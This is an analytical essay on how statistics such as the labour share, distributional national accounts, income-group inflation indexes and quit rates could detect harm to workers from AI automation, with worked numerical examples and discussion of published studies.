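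The published labour share is pay divided by gross output, before subtracting depreciation. If depreciation is a sixth of that output, as it is of GDP, a gross share of 52.7 percent is a net share of about 63 percent. If companies then buy so many short-lived AI chips that depreciation rises to a fifth, the gross share falls to 50.6 percent, even if workers and owners divide the rest as before. That would be another record low, and the fall would be bigger than the break-even drop for a year, although owners had gained nothing at workers' expense. The net share is therefore better for detecting harm. BLS also considers it better for judging how workers share in what is available to consume, but considers the gross share better for comparing pay with productivity.

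**Software and research.** Counting research and software as investment rather than a running cost lowers the measured labour share. A company might have sales of 100 and a wage bill of 60, including 5 for its own researchers. If statisticians treat the research as a running cost, value added is 100 and the labour share is 60 percent. If they treat it as investment, the research adds an asset worth 5, so value added is 105 and the share is 57.1 percent. If the company then moves staff into research until it spends 10 on researchers, with sales and total wages unchanged, the share falls to 54.5 percent. The trend therefore depends on how fast companies shift towards research and software. Owners have gained if the asset is worth what it cost, but failed AI projects also count as investment. When countries start to count data as an asset, around 2029 or 2030, their labour shares will fall again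 for the same reason, without any worker losing pay.

The salary of someone who runs their own incorporated business counts as employee pay, but any profit they take doesn't. An owner who earns $200,000 a year can move $120,000 out of labour income, while doing the same work, by cutting their salary to $80,000 and taking the rest as profit. If owners as a group moved an amount equal to 1 percent of output, the labour share would fall by one percentage point, which is most of the current break-even drop.

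The national accounts count stock options as pay when employees cash them in, because the data don't allow statisticians to record them when employees earn them. In a boom, employees of AI companies could cash in options earned over several years, which would raise measured labour income for a while and could hide falling pay elsewhere. If employees keep the shares, any later gains are capital gains, which the accounts exclude from income.

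The labour share also depends on the mix of industries. In 2014, pay was 74 percent of output in professional and business services and 22 percent in mining. The national share therefore falls if capital-heavy industries grow faster than others, even when no company changes the share of output it pays its workers. Between 1997 and 2014, changes within industries contributed about four times as much to the decline as shifts between them. A rapid expansion of data centres could make the mix more important.

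Some of these choices can make the labour share look too low and others too high, so no single correction works. Publishing the net share and the employee-only share beside the headline figure would show whether all three are falling together, which is more worrying than a fall in only one.

### False alarms and late alarms

Even if the labour share were measured perfectly, a fall would be an ambiguous warning. The share falls for ordinary reasons, such as output recovering before pay at the end of a recession. After the six recessions between 1973 and 2009, it dropped by about 1.3 points on average within three quarters, the same size as the current break-even drop. It can also recover, as it did when it rose from a then-record low of 56.0 percent at the end of 2011 to 58.4 percent by late 2016, on the data available in 2017.

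*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows why the longer trend is also hard to read. Its model divides all work into small tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain complexity, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the tasks that still need people, but it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment in new machines pushes wages back up, because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck.

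In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The table applies their formula to that example, with output set to 1 before any automation.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Labour share | Labour income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.5 | 99% | 4.5 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 91% | 6.6 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 84% | 6.8 |
| 85% | 9.5 | 63% | 6.0 |
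| 90% | 11.0 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 91% | 11.0 | 9% | 1.0 |

As automation increases, wages rise for most of the way and then fall by about 85 percent. By the break-even rule, wages peak at about 82 percent automation, because output grows faster than the labour share falls between 80 and 82 percent, and the share falls faster after that. The labour share gives some warning, since by the time wages peak it has dropped 15 points from its level at 70 percent automation. But there may be little time to act on the warning. If automation went from 61 to 100 percent of tasks at an even pace over five years, going from 82 to 90 percent would take about one year. Over twenty years, it would take about four.

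Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios in which the stock of capital can grow:

- In "business as usual", the tasks that only people can do shrink by 1 percent a year and never run out. Output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages rise indefinitely, although the labour share slips a little. Treating that slip as a sign of coming collapse would be a false alarm.
- In the "baseline AGI" scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete.
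- The "aggressive AGI" scenario reaches the same point in five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- In the "bout of automation", wages collapse early, but some tasks remain beyond machines. Capital eventually catches up, and wages start to grow again around year nine.

Early readings of the labour share could look much the same whether wages will keep rising or are about to collapse. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, a warning might not be a false alarm. When Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, and give it a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years at the same pace of automation, and labour has lost its scarcity value after 25 years.

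In the model, labour's share doesn't always fall to zero. If the supply of complex tasks is endless, the share falls to zero in the long run if automation outpaces investment. If automation is somewhat slower, the share can rise towards 100 percent, because human work becomes the only constraint on production. If automation is slower still, the share settles between those extremes. Under full automation, however, a worker earns only what an equivalent machine earns. In the baseline scenario, output then grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay flat, so labour's share would halve about every four years.

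These simulations assume particular speeds of automation, so their dates are not forecasts. The important result for a statistical office is the shape of the curve, in which a slow decline can become a steep fall within a few quarters. Until that happens, the office could still cite possible data revisions, recessions and past recoveries as reasons to wait.

### Why the share might matter even when pay rises

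People who worry mainly about power object to treating a warning under business as usual as a false alarm. If labour income grows by 2 percent a year and output by 10 percent, then after nine years labour income has risen by about a fifth, but its share of output has roughly halved. Kulveit and colleagues would count that as a loss of influence, even if nobody's pay had fallen.

Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, likewise treats keeping a share of income as keeping influence. He starts from the hope that people could keep their share by taking on ever more complex work, but then notes that high wages give companies a reason to automate. The more a company pays for tasks that machines can't do, the more it can save by finding a machine that can. A high labour share today therefore gives limited protection, since it also means companies have more to gain by replacing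 workers.

The argument from power is a good reason to watch the labour share during a boom, but the share is a rough measure of power. Employees in mining received only 22 percent of the industry's output in 2014, down from 37 percent in 1997, yet a strike could still close a mine. Workers have leverage when production can't go on without them, and the share indicates this only indirectly. People can also hold power as voters or as owners of capital, which the share does not measure.

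The labour share also combines a chief executive's salary with a cleaner's wages. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh let workers differ in how easily machines can replace them. A shrinking group of "superstar" workers then earns ever more, while automation sharply devalues the work of the majority. The labour share could hold steady in such an economy even as most workers became worse off, because the superstars' pay counts as labour income.

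## The case for distributional accounts

Distributional accounts divide a country's total income among groups of households, so a government can see how much of each year's growth went to the poorest half, the middle and the top. They could show most workers falling behind a few very highly paid ones even while the labour share held steady.

Older statistics on inequality don't allow this. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2018), in *Distributional National Accounts*, point out that the Census Bureau's survey figures and the usual tax-based figures cover less than 60 percent of American national income. Suppose GDP grows by 3 percent and the incomes in a survey grow by 1 percent. The survey can't show whether the missing growth went to rich people it didn't reach, into employees' health insurance, or into profits that companies kept.

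Piketty and colleagues allocated all of national income instead. They found that average pre-tax income per adult, adjusted for inflation, grew 60 percent between 1980 and 2014, while the average for the poorer half of adults stayed at about $16,000. The poorer half's share of income fell from about 20 percent to 12 percent, and the top 1 percent's share rose from about 12 percent to 20 percent.

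The accounts also show that top incomes grew mostly through high salaries until the 1990s, and mostly through income from shares and bonds since then. Salaries count as labour income, so a government watching only the labour share could easily have missed the earlier growth.

### How statisticians build the accounts

Piketty and colleagues start with national income rather than GDP because GDP includes depreciation, and dividing that among people would make owners of capital look richer than they are.

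The next step is to identify who received the income. Tax returns are the best record of high incomes, since surveys reach few very rich people and often cap the amounts they record. But some people file no return, and returns leave out untaxed benefits. Piketty and colleagues take a large sample of tax returns and add people from the Current Population Survey, a government household survey, to represent those who don't file. They also use the survey to supply information missing from the returns. For example, they sort workers into 40 groups by wage, marital status and age, estimate from the survey what share of each group has a pension or health plan through their employer, and assign plans to workers in the tax sample at the same rates.

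About 40 percent of national income doesn't appear on individual tax returns, up from 30 percent in the late 1970s. Statisticians have to decide how to allocate this income among people, and most disputes about distributional accounts are about that decision.

Retained profits, for example, make a company's shares more valuable without giving shareholders any cash. Piketty and colleagues estimate each person's shareholdings from the dividends and capital gains on their tax return, then divide all corporate profits in proportion to those holdings. If companies earn 100 and pay out 40, a person with 1 percent of all shares has an income of 1 in the accounts, although they received only 0.4.

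Employers' contributions to health insurance and pensions are easier to assign. The pre-tax income of adults between the median and the top tenth grew by 40 percent between 1980 and 2014. This was faster than tax and survey data suggest, largely because of these untaxed benefits.

Piketty and colleagues calculate income after tax by subtracting all taxes and adding all government spending. Statisticians can use surveys to identify who receives cash benefits, but not who receives spending on the army and the courts, so they have to pick a rule for dividing that spending, such as an equal amount per person or an amount in proportion to income.

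Distributional accounts differ in how they rank incomes. Piketty and colleagues split a couple's income equally and rank individual adults. BEA ranks households by their income divided by the square root of household size, so a family of four with $100,000 ranks the same as a single person with $50,000.

The figures for the groups must also add up to the national total. *The Feasibility of a Quarterly Distribution of Personal Income* (Fixler, Gindelsky and Kornfeld, 2021) gives a small example of how BEA does this. Forty people report a total of $6,500 in a survey, but the national accounts show $10,000. Statisticians multiply every answer by 10,000/6,500, or about 1.54, so a reported $100 becomes $154, $500 becomes $769, and $0 remains $0.

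In this example, scaling changes nobody's share of the total, but in practice it does, because BEA scales about 75 kinds of income separately. If the survey captures nine-tenths of wages but only half of dividends, BEA scales dividends up by much more, and households that live on dividends end up with a larger share of total income. The method assumes that everyone who reports a kind of income understates it by the same proportion.

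BEA starts from the survey rather than tax records, and it distributes personal income, a narrower total that excludes companies' retained profits. If AI companies kept their profits to build data centres, BEA's figures would leave out a gain that Piketty and colleagues would assign to shareholders.

### Growth for the average person

The usual growth rate weights every dollar equally, so people count in proportion to their income. With distributional accounts, statisticians can calculate a growth rate that counts each person equally.

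In a hypothetical economy, the top tenth of people receive half of all income. In one year their income grows by 8 percent, while everyone else's falls by 1 percent.

| | Share of people | Share of income | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 10% | 50% | +8% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 50% | −1% |

If a tenth of people receive half of all income and their incomes grow by 8 percent while everyone else's fall by 1 percent, total income grows by 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 percent. But the average of people's own growth rates is 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 percent.

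The person-weighted rate is much closer to most people's experience, but a large enough gain at the top can distort it too. If the top tenth had gained 10 percent, the rate would have been +0.1 percent, even though the other nine-tenths still lost 1 percent. A government would do better to publish each group's growth so that readers can see that loss.

Even growth rates for income groups don't track particular people. Suppose five households have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. The next year, the household with 40 loses its main job and drops to 10, while the household with 10 finds better work and rises to 40. The accounts for the two years are identical, although one household has lost three-quarters of its income. Fixler and colleagues would have liked to follow the same households from quarter to quarter, but no American dataset allows it. This is a serious gap for measuring the effects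 of AI, because a displaced programmer could fall from the second-highest fifth to the lowest without changing the figure for either group.

### The American release of June 2026

BEA published its latest accounts on 16 June 2026, with revised figures for 2000 to 2023, provisional figures for 2024, and an experimental nowcast for 2025 (BEA, 2026). A nowcast estimates a recent period before the full source data arrive.

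In 2024, the top tenth's share of personal income equaled its 2022 level, the highest since the series began in 2000. Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024* reports that since 2019, wages in the bottom nine-tenths have grown about half a percentage point a year faster than they did between 2000 and 2019, while wages in the top tenth have grown more slowly than before. Inequality still didn't fall, because the top tenth's interest and dividends grew by nearly 4 percent a year. Someone who looked only at wages would have expected inequality to fall.

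The nowcast for 2025 divides households into fifths. The table uses the figures from BEA's *Distribution of Personal Income*, before inflation.

| Fifth of households | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 | Income growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 5.3% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| Second | 9.5% | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| Middle | 13.4% | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| Fourth | 19.0% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Richest | 52.8% | 52.7% | 4.6% |

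Weighting each fifth equally gives growth of 5.0 percent, and weighting by income gives 4.9 percent. On these figures, growth reached most households in 2025. Equitable Growth (2026), a research organisation that has campaigned for these statistics, calculated that income grew least for the poorest fifth, by 1.5 percent after inflation, compared with 2.7 percent for the middle three-fifths and 2 percent for the richest fifth.

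However, the gap at the bottom may not be real. In BEA's tests, the nowcast missed the poorest fifth's share of income by an average of 0.2 percentage points. That share is only 5.2 percent, so the error is about 4 percent of the group's income, as large as its estimated growth for the year. The same error for the richest fifth would be about 0.4 percent of its income. The nowcast is therefore much better at measuring growth at the top than at the bottom, where people can least afford a loss.

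#### Different prices for different incomes

The release also included BEA's first inflation figures for each tenth of households by income. The method uses one national price for each kind of good and changes only the weights, so a group's inflation rate depends on what it buys.

Gindelsky and Martin developed the index in *Rethinking Inflation Heterogeneity* (2025). They found that between 2000 and 2012 prices rose by about 31 percent for the poorest tenth and 27 percent for the richest tenth, a gap of about 0.3 percentage points a year. Between 2012 and 2023 prices rose faster for the richest tenth, mainly because of the rising price of financial services and insurance, which make up 11 percent of the richest fifth's spending and 4.5 percent of the poorest fifth's. Studies based on the consumer price index show a larger and more persistent disadvantage for poor households, partly because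 that index leaves out most of these financial services.

An index of this kind should help detect the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which AI makes entertainment nearly free while food and housing become unaffordable. It might still understate the harm. Food, housing and utilities make up 30 percent of the poorest fifth's spending in these accounts and 24 percent of the richest fifth's. If those prices rose by 20 percent and all others stayed the same, measured inflation would be 6 percent for the poorest fifth and 4.7 percent for the richest.

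The difference is small because the accounts also count what others spend on a household's behalf. Health care is 19 percent of the poorest fifth's total, and government programmes pay for much of it. A household can't use its Medicaid coverage to pay the rent, so the 6 percent figure understates how much the rise would hurt. The index also assumes that rich and poor pay the same price for each item, so it would not show whether shops were using AI to charge poorer customers more.

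### Getting the figures sooner

BEA's full accounts are slow. The main survey arrives about nine months after the end of the year. BEA publishes provisional accounts after about a year and needs another year for more complete data. For 2024, it publishes only ranges for the top 1 and top 5 percent, because the tax data that largely determine those figures haven't arrived.

The nowcast could normally come out a month after the year ends, but the government shutdown in late 2025 delayed this year's release, which took five and a half months. Cornwall and Gindelsky (2024) explain in *Nowcasting Distributional National Accounts for the United States* that the nowcast needs no new survey and takes minutes to run. It therefore costs almost nothing, as long as the annual survey it is trained on is still funded.

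A quarterly version looks much harder to produce. Applying last year's distribution to this quarter's totals can't show a change in inequality, because it keeps each group's share of income fixed. In an example from Fixler and colleagues, total income moves from $12,000 to $10,000, then $11,000 and $14,000 over four quarters, and inequality is the same in each. Applying the shares separately to wages, dividends and benefits is better, but when they tested a simplified forecast on the Great Recession, it significantly underestimated inequality and sometimes showed it rising when it was falling.

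The same shortcut can still be informative. Equitable Growth's *Personal Income in the United States nudges up in May* applies the 2024 pattern to monthly totals for 2026. Household income fell by 0.76 percent in six months while GDP grew, and in the latest three months the poorer half lost the most. A government would want to detect this kind of divergence, though the main cause here was cuts to health insurance subsidies, not AI. The estimate could capture it because government benefits have their own total in the national accounts and go disproportionately to the poorer half.

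Other organisations publish faster or broader series:

| Series | What it covers | Frequency and delay | Data and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEA nowcast | Personal income, by fifth | Yearly, from one month after the year | Existing totals; minutes to run |
| Realtime Inequality | National income and wealth, up to the top 0.01% | Monthly | Existing payroll and survey data |
| Federal Reserve wealth accounts | Household wealth, by group | Quarterly | A survey every three years |
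| Eurostat flash estimates | Household income in EU countries | Yearly, before the full survey results | A detailed model of taxes and benefits |
| OECD method | Household income, comparable between countries | Yearly in the US, with BEA's usual delay | Adapts each country's own accounts |

The economists Thomas Blanchet, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman run Realtime Inequality. It combines the monthly household survey with a quarterly census of payrolls to estimate how wages are changing at each level, and it models unemployment benefits for each person. Cornwall and Gindelsky find that its estimates are reasonably accurate in stable periods but have significant errors in turbulent ones. Both work on the competing BEA series, so an independent comparison would be useful. Realtime Inequality's big advantage for studying AI is that it covers the very top of the distribution and uses current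 evidence on who earns what.

The Federal Reserve's wealth accounts, which go back to 1989, combine quarterly totals for assets and debts with a survey of household finances conducted every three years. Between surveys, the Fed has to estimate how wealth is distributed. It significantly revised its estimates for 2020 and 2021 after the 2022 survey arrived. The distribution shown in a quarterly release can therefore be about three years out of date.

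European statistical offices mostly use simulation. They take households from an older survey, change their jobs and earnings to match recent labour-market data, and apply the current tax and benefit rules to each one. Besides measuring inequality, this lets a government test a policy, which the American nowcast can't do. Simulation also takes more work. A review of European methods found that each estimate took 24 days on average, with a range of 8 to 90. These models, too, sometimes got the direction of change wrong during the pandemic.

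In 2009, a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended adding distribution to the national accounts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, then set up an expert group, and BEA publishes a second version of its distributional accounts that follows the group's guidance. Accounts that follow the same guidance would help a government compare its own distribution with that of a country where AI had spread faster or slower.

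### The argument over the top 1 percent

The best-known objection to distributional accounts is that two expert teams reached very different results using the same definition of national income and the same tax data. In *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), Gerald Auten of the US Treasury and David Splinter of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation find that top income shares are lower, and have risen less since 1980, than Piketty and colleagues estimate.

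Estimates of the top 1 percent's share of income differ most after taxes and government spending are included. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Measuring Income Inequality*, Piketty and colleagues find that this share rose from 9 percent in 1960 to 15 percent in 2019, while Auten and Splinter find that it rose from 8 to 9 percent. Before tax, both teams find a clear increase between 1979 and 2019, of 8.3 percentage points for Piketty and colleagues and 4.4 for Auten and Splinter.

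Nobody disputes that the income on tax returns has become much more concentrated. The teams disagree about income that isn't on the returns. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, estimated how much each assumption adds to the gap between the two series:

| Type of income | Auten and Splinter assign it | Piketty and colleagues assign it | Effect on the top 1% share's rise, 1979–2019 |
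|---|---|---|---|
| Untaxed partnership income | to sole proprietors | to partners | 1.3 points |
| Untaxed income of S-corporations (private firms whose owners pay the tax) | to owners of ordinary corporations | to the firms' own owners | 0.4 |
| Undetected tax evasion | more to lower earners | in proportion to reported income | 0.4 |
| Retained profits | mostly in proportion to dividends | in proportion to shareholdings | 0.4 |
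| Pension funds' investment income | by all pension rights | by funded pensions only | 0.3 |
| Sales taxes | in a way that reduces inequality | neutrally | 0.5 |
| Government services (after tax only) | half equally per person | in proportion to income | 0.8 |
| Government deficit (after tax only) | more to the rich | neutrally | 0.2 |

Partnership income makes the biggest difference before tax. American tax law lets a business deduct the cost of equipment faster than the equipment wears out. In 2019, partnerships deducted $589 billion, while BEA put their true depreciation at $178 billion. The other $411 billion, or 2.4 percent of national income, was real income on which nobody paid tax. Piketty and colleagues traced it through Auten and Splinter's code and found that they had assigned most of it to sole proprietors, such as farmers and Uber drivers. The top 1 percent earn 80 percent of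 taxable partnership income but only 15 percent of sole proprietors' income.

Piketty and colleagues have the better argument here, since the income belongs to the businesses that claimed the deductions. The dispute also matters for AI because data centres are full of expensive, short-lived equipment. If partnerships own more data centres, more of the gains from AI will fall into this disputed category.

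Evasion is harder to settle. Tax inspectors audit a random sample of returns, but they estimate that even those audits miss two-thirds of unreported income. Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on “Income Inequality in the United States”*, argue that Auten and Splinter's results depend on how they distribute this undetected income. Piketty and colleagues add that random audits barely examine large partnerships, where rich people earn much of their income. Both teams have to extrapolate because nobody has observed the missing income.

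Data can't settle how to count government services in household income. Auten and Splinter allocate about $4,500 per person in 2019 for services such as defence, police and schools, or $18,000 for a family of four. Including this amount would make harm from AI harder to detect, because a family that lost its wages would still appear to have $18,000 that it can't spend on food. Household disposable income excluding these services is a better measure for that purpose, although including them may be a fair way to describe who benefits from the state.

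Auten and Splinter deny that their assumptions drive the result. In a reply quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), they call their method "fundamentally a data-driven approach" and report that other assumptions change the top 1 percent's share very little. They later extended their series to 2022. In the abstract, reproduced in Unassuming Economist's *Income Inequality in the United States*, they report that pandemic relief offset the whole increase in overall inequality, and that after-tax inequality rose once the relief ended.

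Piketty and his colleagues have become a little more cautious. In 2024, they wrote that Auten and Splinter's results become similar to theirs after corrections, which by their figures closed about 85 percent of the pre-tax gap. A newer version, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), attributes three-quarters of the discrepancies to eight "methodological differences".

This dispute is a limited problem for a government watching for an AI shock. Before tax, the two series differ by 3.9 points over 40 years, or about 0.1 points a year. If AI moved 5 percent of national income to the top 1 percent within three years, both teams would probably detect it, as long as the money appeared on tax returns. The disagreement would become serious if the gains went mainly into retained profits, partnerships and other untaxed income, because each team's estimates would then depend heavily on its assumptions.

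### Why a nowcast could miss a sudden shift

BEA's nowcast is based on past relationships between national totals and the distribution of income. The totals include wages, business owners' income, interest and dividends, unemployment benefits, Medicare, Medicaid and tax credits, each as a share of personal income. The model first predicts an overall index of inequality, then uses that prediction and the two previous years' shares to predict each fifth's share of income.

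It had only 23 years of data in the 2024 version, and the totals tend to move together, so an ordinary regression would easily mistake coincidences for patterns. Cornwall and Gindelsky use an "elastic net", which chooses the coefficients β that fit the past best while keeping this penalty below a limit:

(1 − α) × Σ|β| + α × Σβ²

The first part shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero. The second keeps the model stable when predictors overlap, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

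Cornwall and Gindelsky tested the method by withholding each recent year's data from the model and then nowcasting that year. In the published version, they report average errors of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The predicted direction of change was correct at least 90 percent of the time, and always in the pandemic years. They count a prediction as correct if either the forecast or the outcome was "no change", which makes the test easier. The largest error was in 2020, when the richest fifth's share was 0.6 points higher than the nowcast and the next fifth's was 0.5 points lower.

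That result is impressive for a year unlike any in the training data, but the pandemic suited the method because its effects on the distribution came largely through unemployment benefits and stimulus payments, which the national accounts record separately. Cornwall and Gindelsky also designed the model after the pandemic, and they exempted tax credits from the penalty because they knew how much stimulus payments had mattered.

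AI could change the distribution of income without moving these totals. Suppose personal income is 100 and wages are 60. AI lets companies cut the pay of office workers in the second-richest fifth by 3 and pay 3 more to managers and engineers in the richest fifth. Total wages are still 60. The nowcast would have the same inputs and show almost no change, although the richest fifth's share had risen by 3 points, five times the nowcast's error in 2020.

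Layoffs would give the model more information, because unemployment benefits would rise. But it would still treat the newly unemployed as similar to the unemployed of earlier recessions. If they were well-paid lawyers and programmers instead, it could assign the losses to the wrong fifth of the income distribution.

The nowcast also can't show changes within the richest fifth. If the top 1 percent's share rose by 3 points at the expense of everyone else in that fifth, including many doctors and software engineers, the fifth's total share would stay the same.

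The annual accounts would eventually show these changes, because they use a new survey each year. But if a shift began in January 2027, the provisional accounts for that year would normally come out around the end of 2028, and the more complete ones around the end of 2029. In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years, which would be early 2030.

Current payroll data are the most promising remedy. Realtime Inequality already uses them, so it should be more likely to show pay shifting from one group of workers to another. Its record in 2020 justifies caution about any single month's figures, but a government could compare them with the nowcast and investigate when the two differ.

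### Gains on AI shares

Most distributional accounts of income follow the national accounts in leaving out capital gains, including gains on AI shares. Suppose investors become more optimistic about an AI company, and its value doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion. A founder who owns a tenth of it is now $10 billion richer, but these accounts would not count that gain as income.

BEA's accounts would add nothing to the founder's income, since they leave out retained profits too. Piketty and colleagues would count a tenth of the profit, or $0.2 billion, as the founder's income. They argue that this captures much of the gain in the long run, because reinvested profits make shares more valuable. Their definition leaves out the other $9.8 billion of the founder's gain, which comes from a change in investors' expectations.

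The data might not attribute the founder's $0.2 billion to the founder either. Piketty and colleagues estimate shareholdings from dividends and realised capital gains. If a founder receives no dividends and sells no shares, their method would attribute the founder's profit to other shareholders. They considered this problem and found little sign of it in the past. In 1976, for example, when the top tax rate was 70 percent, the richest 0.1 percent still received dividends worth 4.7 percent of their shares, close to the average of 5.1 percent. An AI boom centred on young companies that pay no dividends would be a harder test of the method.

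Some economists want to add unrealised gains to national income. According to a reply to one such proposal, quoted by TaxProf Blog, these gains reflect volatile asset prices, not production, and including them would exaggerate top incomes. The objection makes practical sense, because if share prices fell by a third in a year, the accounts would show a large drop in inequality even though nobody's wages had improved.

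Leaving capital gains out of income makes it more important to publish wealth alongside it. Share prices depend on expected future profits, so if investors came to believe that AI would replace much of the workforce, the wealth of AI shareholders could jump years before their incomes did. The Federal Reserve's quarterly accounts would record the rise in total share values, but the Fed would have to use an older survey to estimate whose shares had risen. The accounts also wouldn't show whether the rise reflected a correct forecast or a bubble.

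## The case for measuring workers' bargaining power

Income and wealth figures record what people have already gained or lost. Workers can lose leverage before those figures change, because an employer who could automate a job can use that possibility to hold down pay without automating anything. Some economists would therefore track workers' bargaining power, meaning their ability to get better pay and conditions than the minimum they would accept.

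Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School gave Quartz (2026) the example of a junior associate at a law firm who could once demand 20 percent of billable hours but now takes 10 percent, because "if you demand anything more, there's AI". The associate still has a job and the firm bills more than before, so employment and GDP both look healthy.

The labour share would fall in this case, but it can also fall while wages rise, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that rising wages are the more likely result. They show that in a competitive economy, for any amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at one labour share. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrial countries, so further automation should raise pay. Their proof assumes that employers compete for workers.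 If employers can set pay instead, the share can fall with no extra output to push wages up. Measures of bargaining power could help a government tell whether a falling share reflects automation or employers' power to set pay.

### How a job can pay less without disappearing

In the standard model of wage bargaining, the wage is a weighted average:

wage = β × what the worker produces + (1 − β) × what the worker could get elsewhere

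The weight β, between 0 and 1, is the worker's bargaining strength. At 0 the worker earns only what they could get elsewhere, and at 1 they receive everything they produce.

Suppose an insurance clerk produces $50 an hour, could expect $30 elsewhere, and has a β of 0.4. The wage is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = $38. Other insurers then start using AI and stop hiring clerks, so the clerk could now expect only $25 elsewhere. The wage falls to 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 25 = $35, a cut of 8 percent. The clerk still produces $50 an hour and nobody has lost a job, but $3 an hour has moved from pay to profit. (Economists often use "bargaining power" for β alone, which hasn't changed here. The clerk is worse off all the same.)

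The employer's alternatives matter too. If software could do the clerk's work for $42 an hour, the clerk would be worth at most $42 to the employer, so 42 replaces 50 in the formula. The last column of the table repeats the calculations for a clerk with a strong union and a β of 0.7.

| | Worth to employer | Available elsewhere | Wage, β = 0.4 | Wage, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50 | $30 | $38.00 | $44.00 |
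| Fewer jobs elsewhere | $50 | $25 | $35.00 | $42.50 |
| Software available at $42 | $42 | $30 | $34.80 | $38.40 |
| Both | $42 | $25 | $31.80 | $36.90 |

One objection to the software row is that an employer paying $38 would lose money by switching to software at $42, so the clerk could ignore a threat to switch. In some bargaining models, an alternative affects the deal only if it is better than the deal, and the weaker clerk's pay would then stay at $38. The unionised clerk at $44 lacks this protection because the software is cheaper.

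Two studies suggest that the threat of automation affects pay. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) combined American survey data with an index of how easily machines could do each job. It found that the threat lowers wages even where nobody has adopted the technology, and lowers them more where unions are stronger. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) compared German regions by their exposure to industrial robots. It found that exposure increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker.

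These findings about unions can both be right, even though they seem to conflict. In the table, the software costs the unionised clerk more ($5.60 against $3.20) because that clerk had more to lose, while the loss of jobs elsewhere costs the clerk with less bargaining power more ($3 against $1.50). The studies also measure different outcomes, wages in one and the gap between pay and productivity in the other.

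The most detailed evidence on AI itself comes from *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026). It compares occupations in American office-based industries before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, according to their AI exposure, the extent to which AI could do or speed up their tasks. By 2025, median pay in highly exposed occupations had fallen 4.9 percent relative to occupations with little exposure, with no detectable difference in employment. By mid-2026, the relative fall in starting pay was 10.8 percent. Workers in exposed jobs also moved directly to another employer much less often, though they were no more likely to be out of work.

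Departures from exposed jobs dropped in 2023, but the fall in median pay became statistically clear only in 2024. Starting pay also fell in 2023. The drop in departures therefore gave about a year's warning of lower pay for people already in jobs, but none for new hires.

The size of the pay cut is uncertain. The estimate for median pay is only about a quarter as large without the weights that Azar and colleagues use to make occupations comparable. They also can't tell whether employers gained power or needed fewer of these workers. Some workers may have gained bargaining power, since those who listed AI skills on their profiles had starting pay 8 to 9 percent higher than comparable colleagues.

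The labor market looks calmer in Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to official employment records. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported being more productive. Tasks and occupations changed, but hours and earnings stayed the same on balance.

### Quits and moves between jobs

Nobody can observe β or a worker's best alternative directly, so governments must use proxies. The most familiar is the quit rate, the percentage of employees who leave voluntarily in a month. People usually quit when they have a better option, so a high rate suggests good alternatives.

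The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) puts American quits at 3.3 million in October, or 2.1 percent of employees. That was 320,000 more than a year earlier, and the rate was up from the 1.9 percent that Indeed Hiring Lab reported for May. On this measure, American workers gained leverage during 2026. The agency published the October figures on 1 December, a month after the period ended. It also raised its September estimate by 69,000 in that release, so a small monthly change means little.

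Quits also predict pay. Writing on the blog Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed economists compared a broad set of indicators and found that wage growth was most closely related to the quit rate and the number of vacancies per job seeker. They combined the two into an index, which the bank now updates regularly. In a January 2026 post, they reported that the index also forecasts wage growth better than the other measures of labour-market tightness. This is good evidence that workers' bargaining power changes before pay does in ordinary booms and slumps. AI could weaken the relationship if employers who refuse a raise started to rely on software instead of other job applicants.

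The quit rate misses workers who get a raise by threatening to leave, and it doesn't distinguish people who stay because they are content from those who stay because they are afraid. For detecting harm from AI, the bigger problem is that the survey behind it covers industries, not occupations. An insurer's clerks could be stuck while its salespeople quit freely, and the industry's figure might not change. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) noted that in October vacancies jumped in finance and professional services, where jobs seem most vulnerable to AI, while the national quit rate slipped. Those figures don't show whether the vacancies were for exposed jobs.

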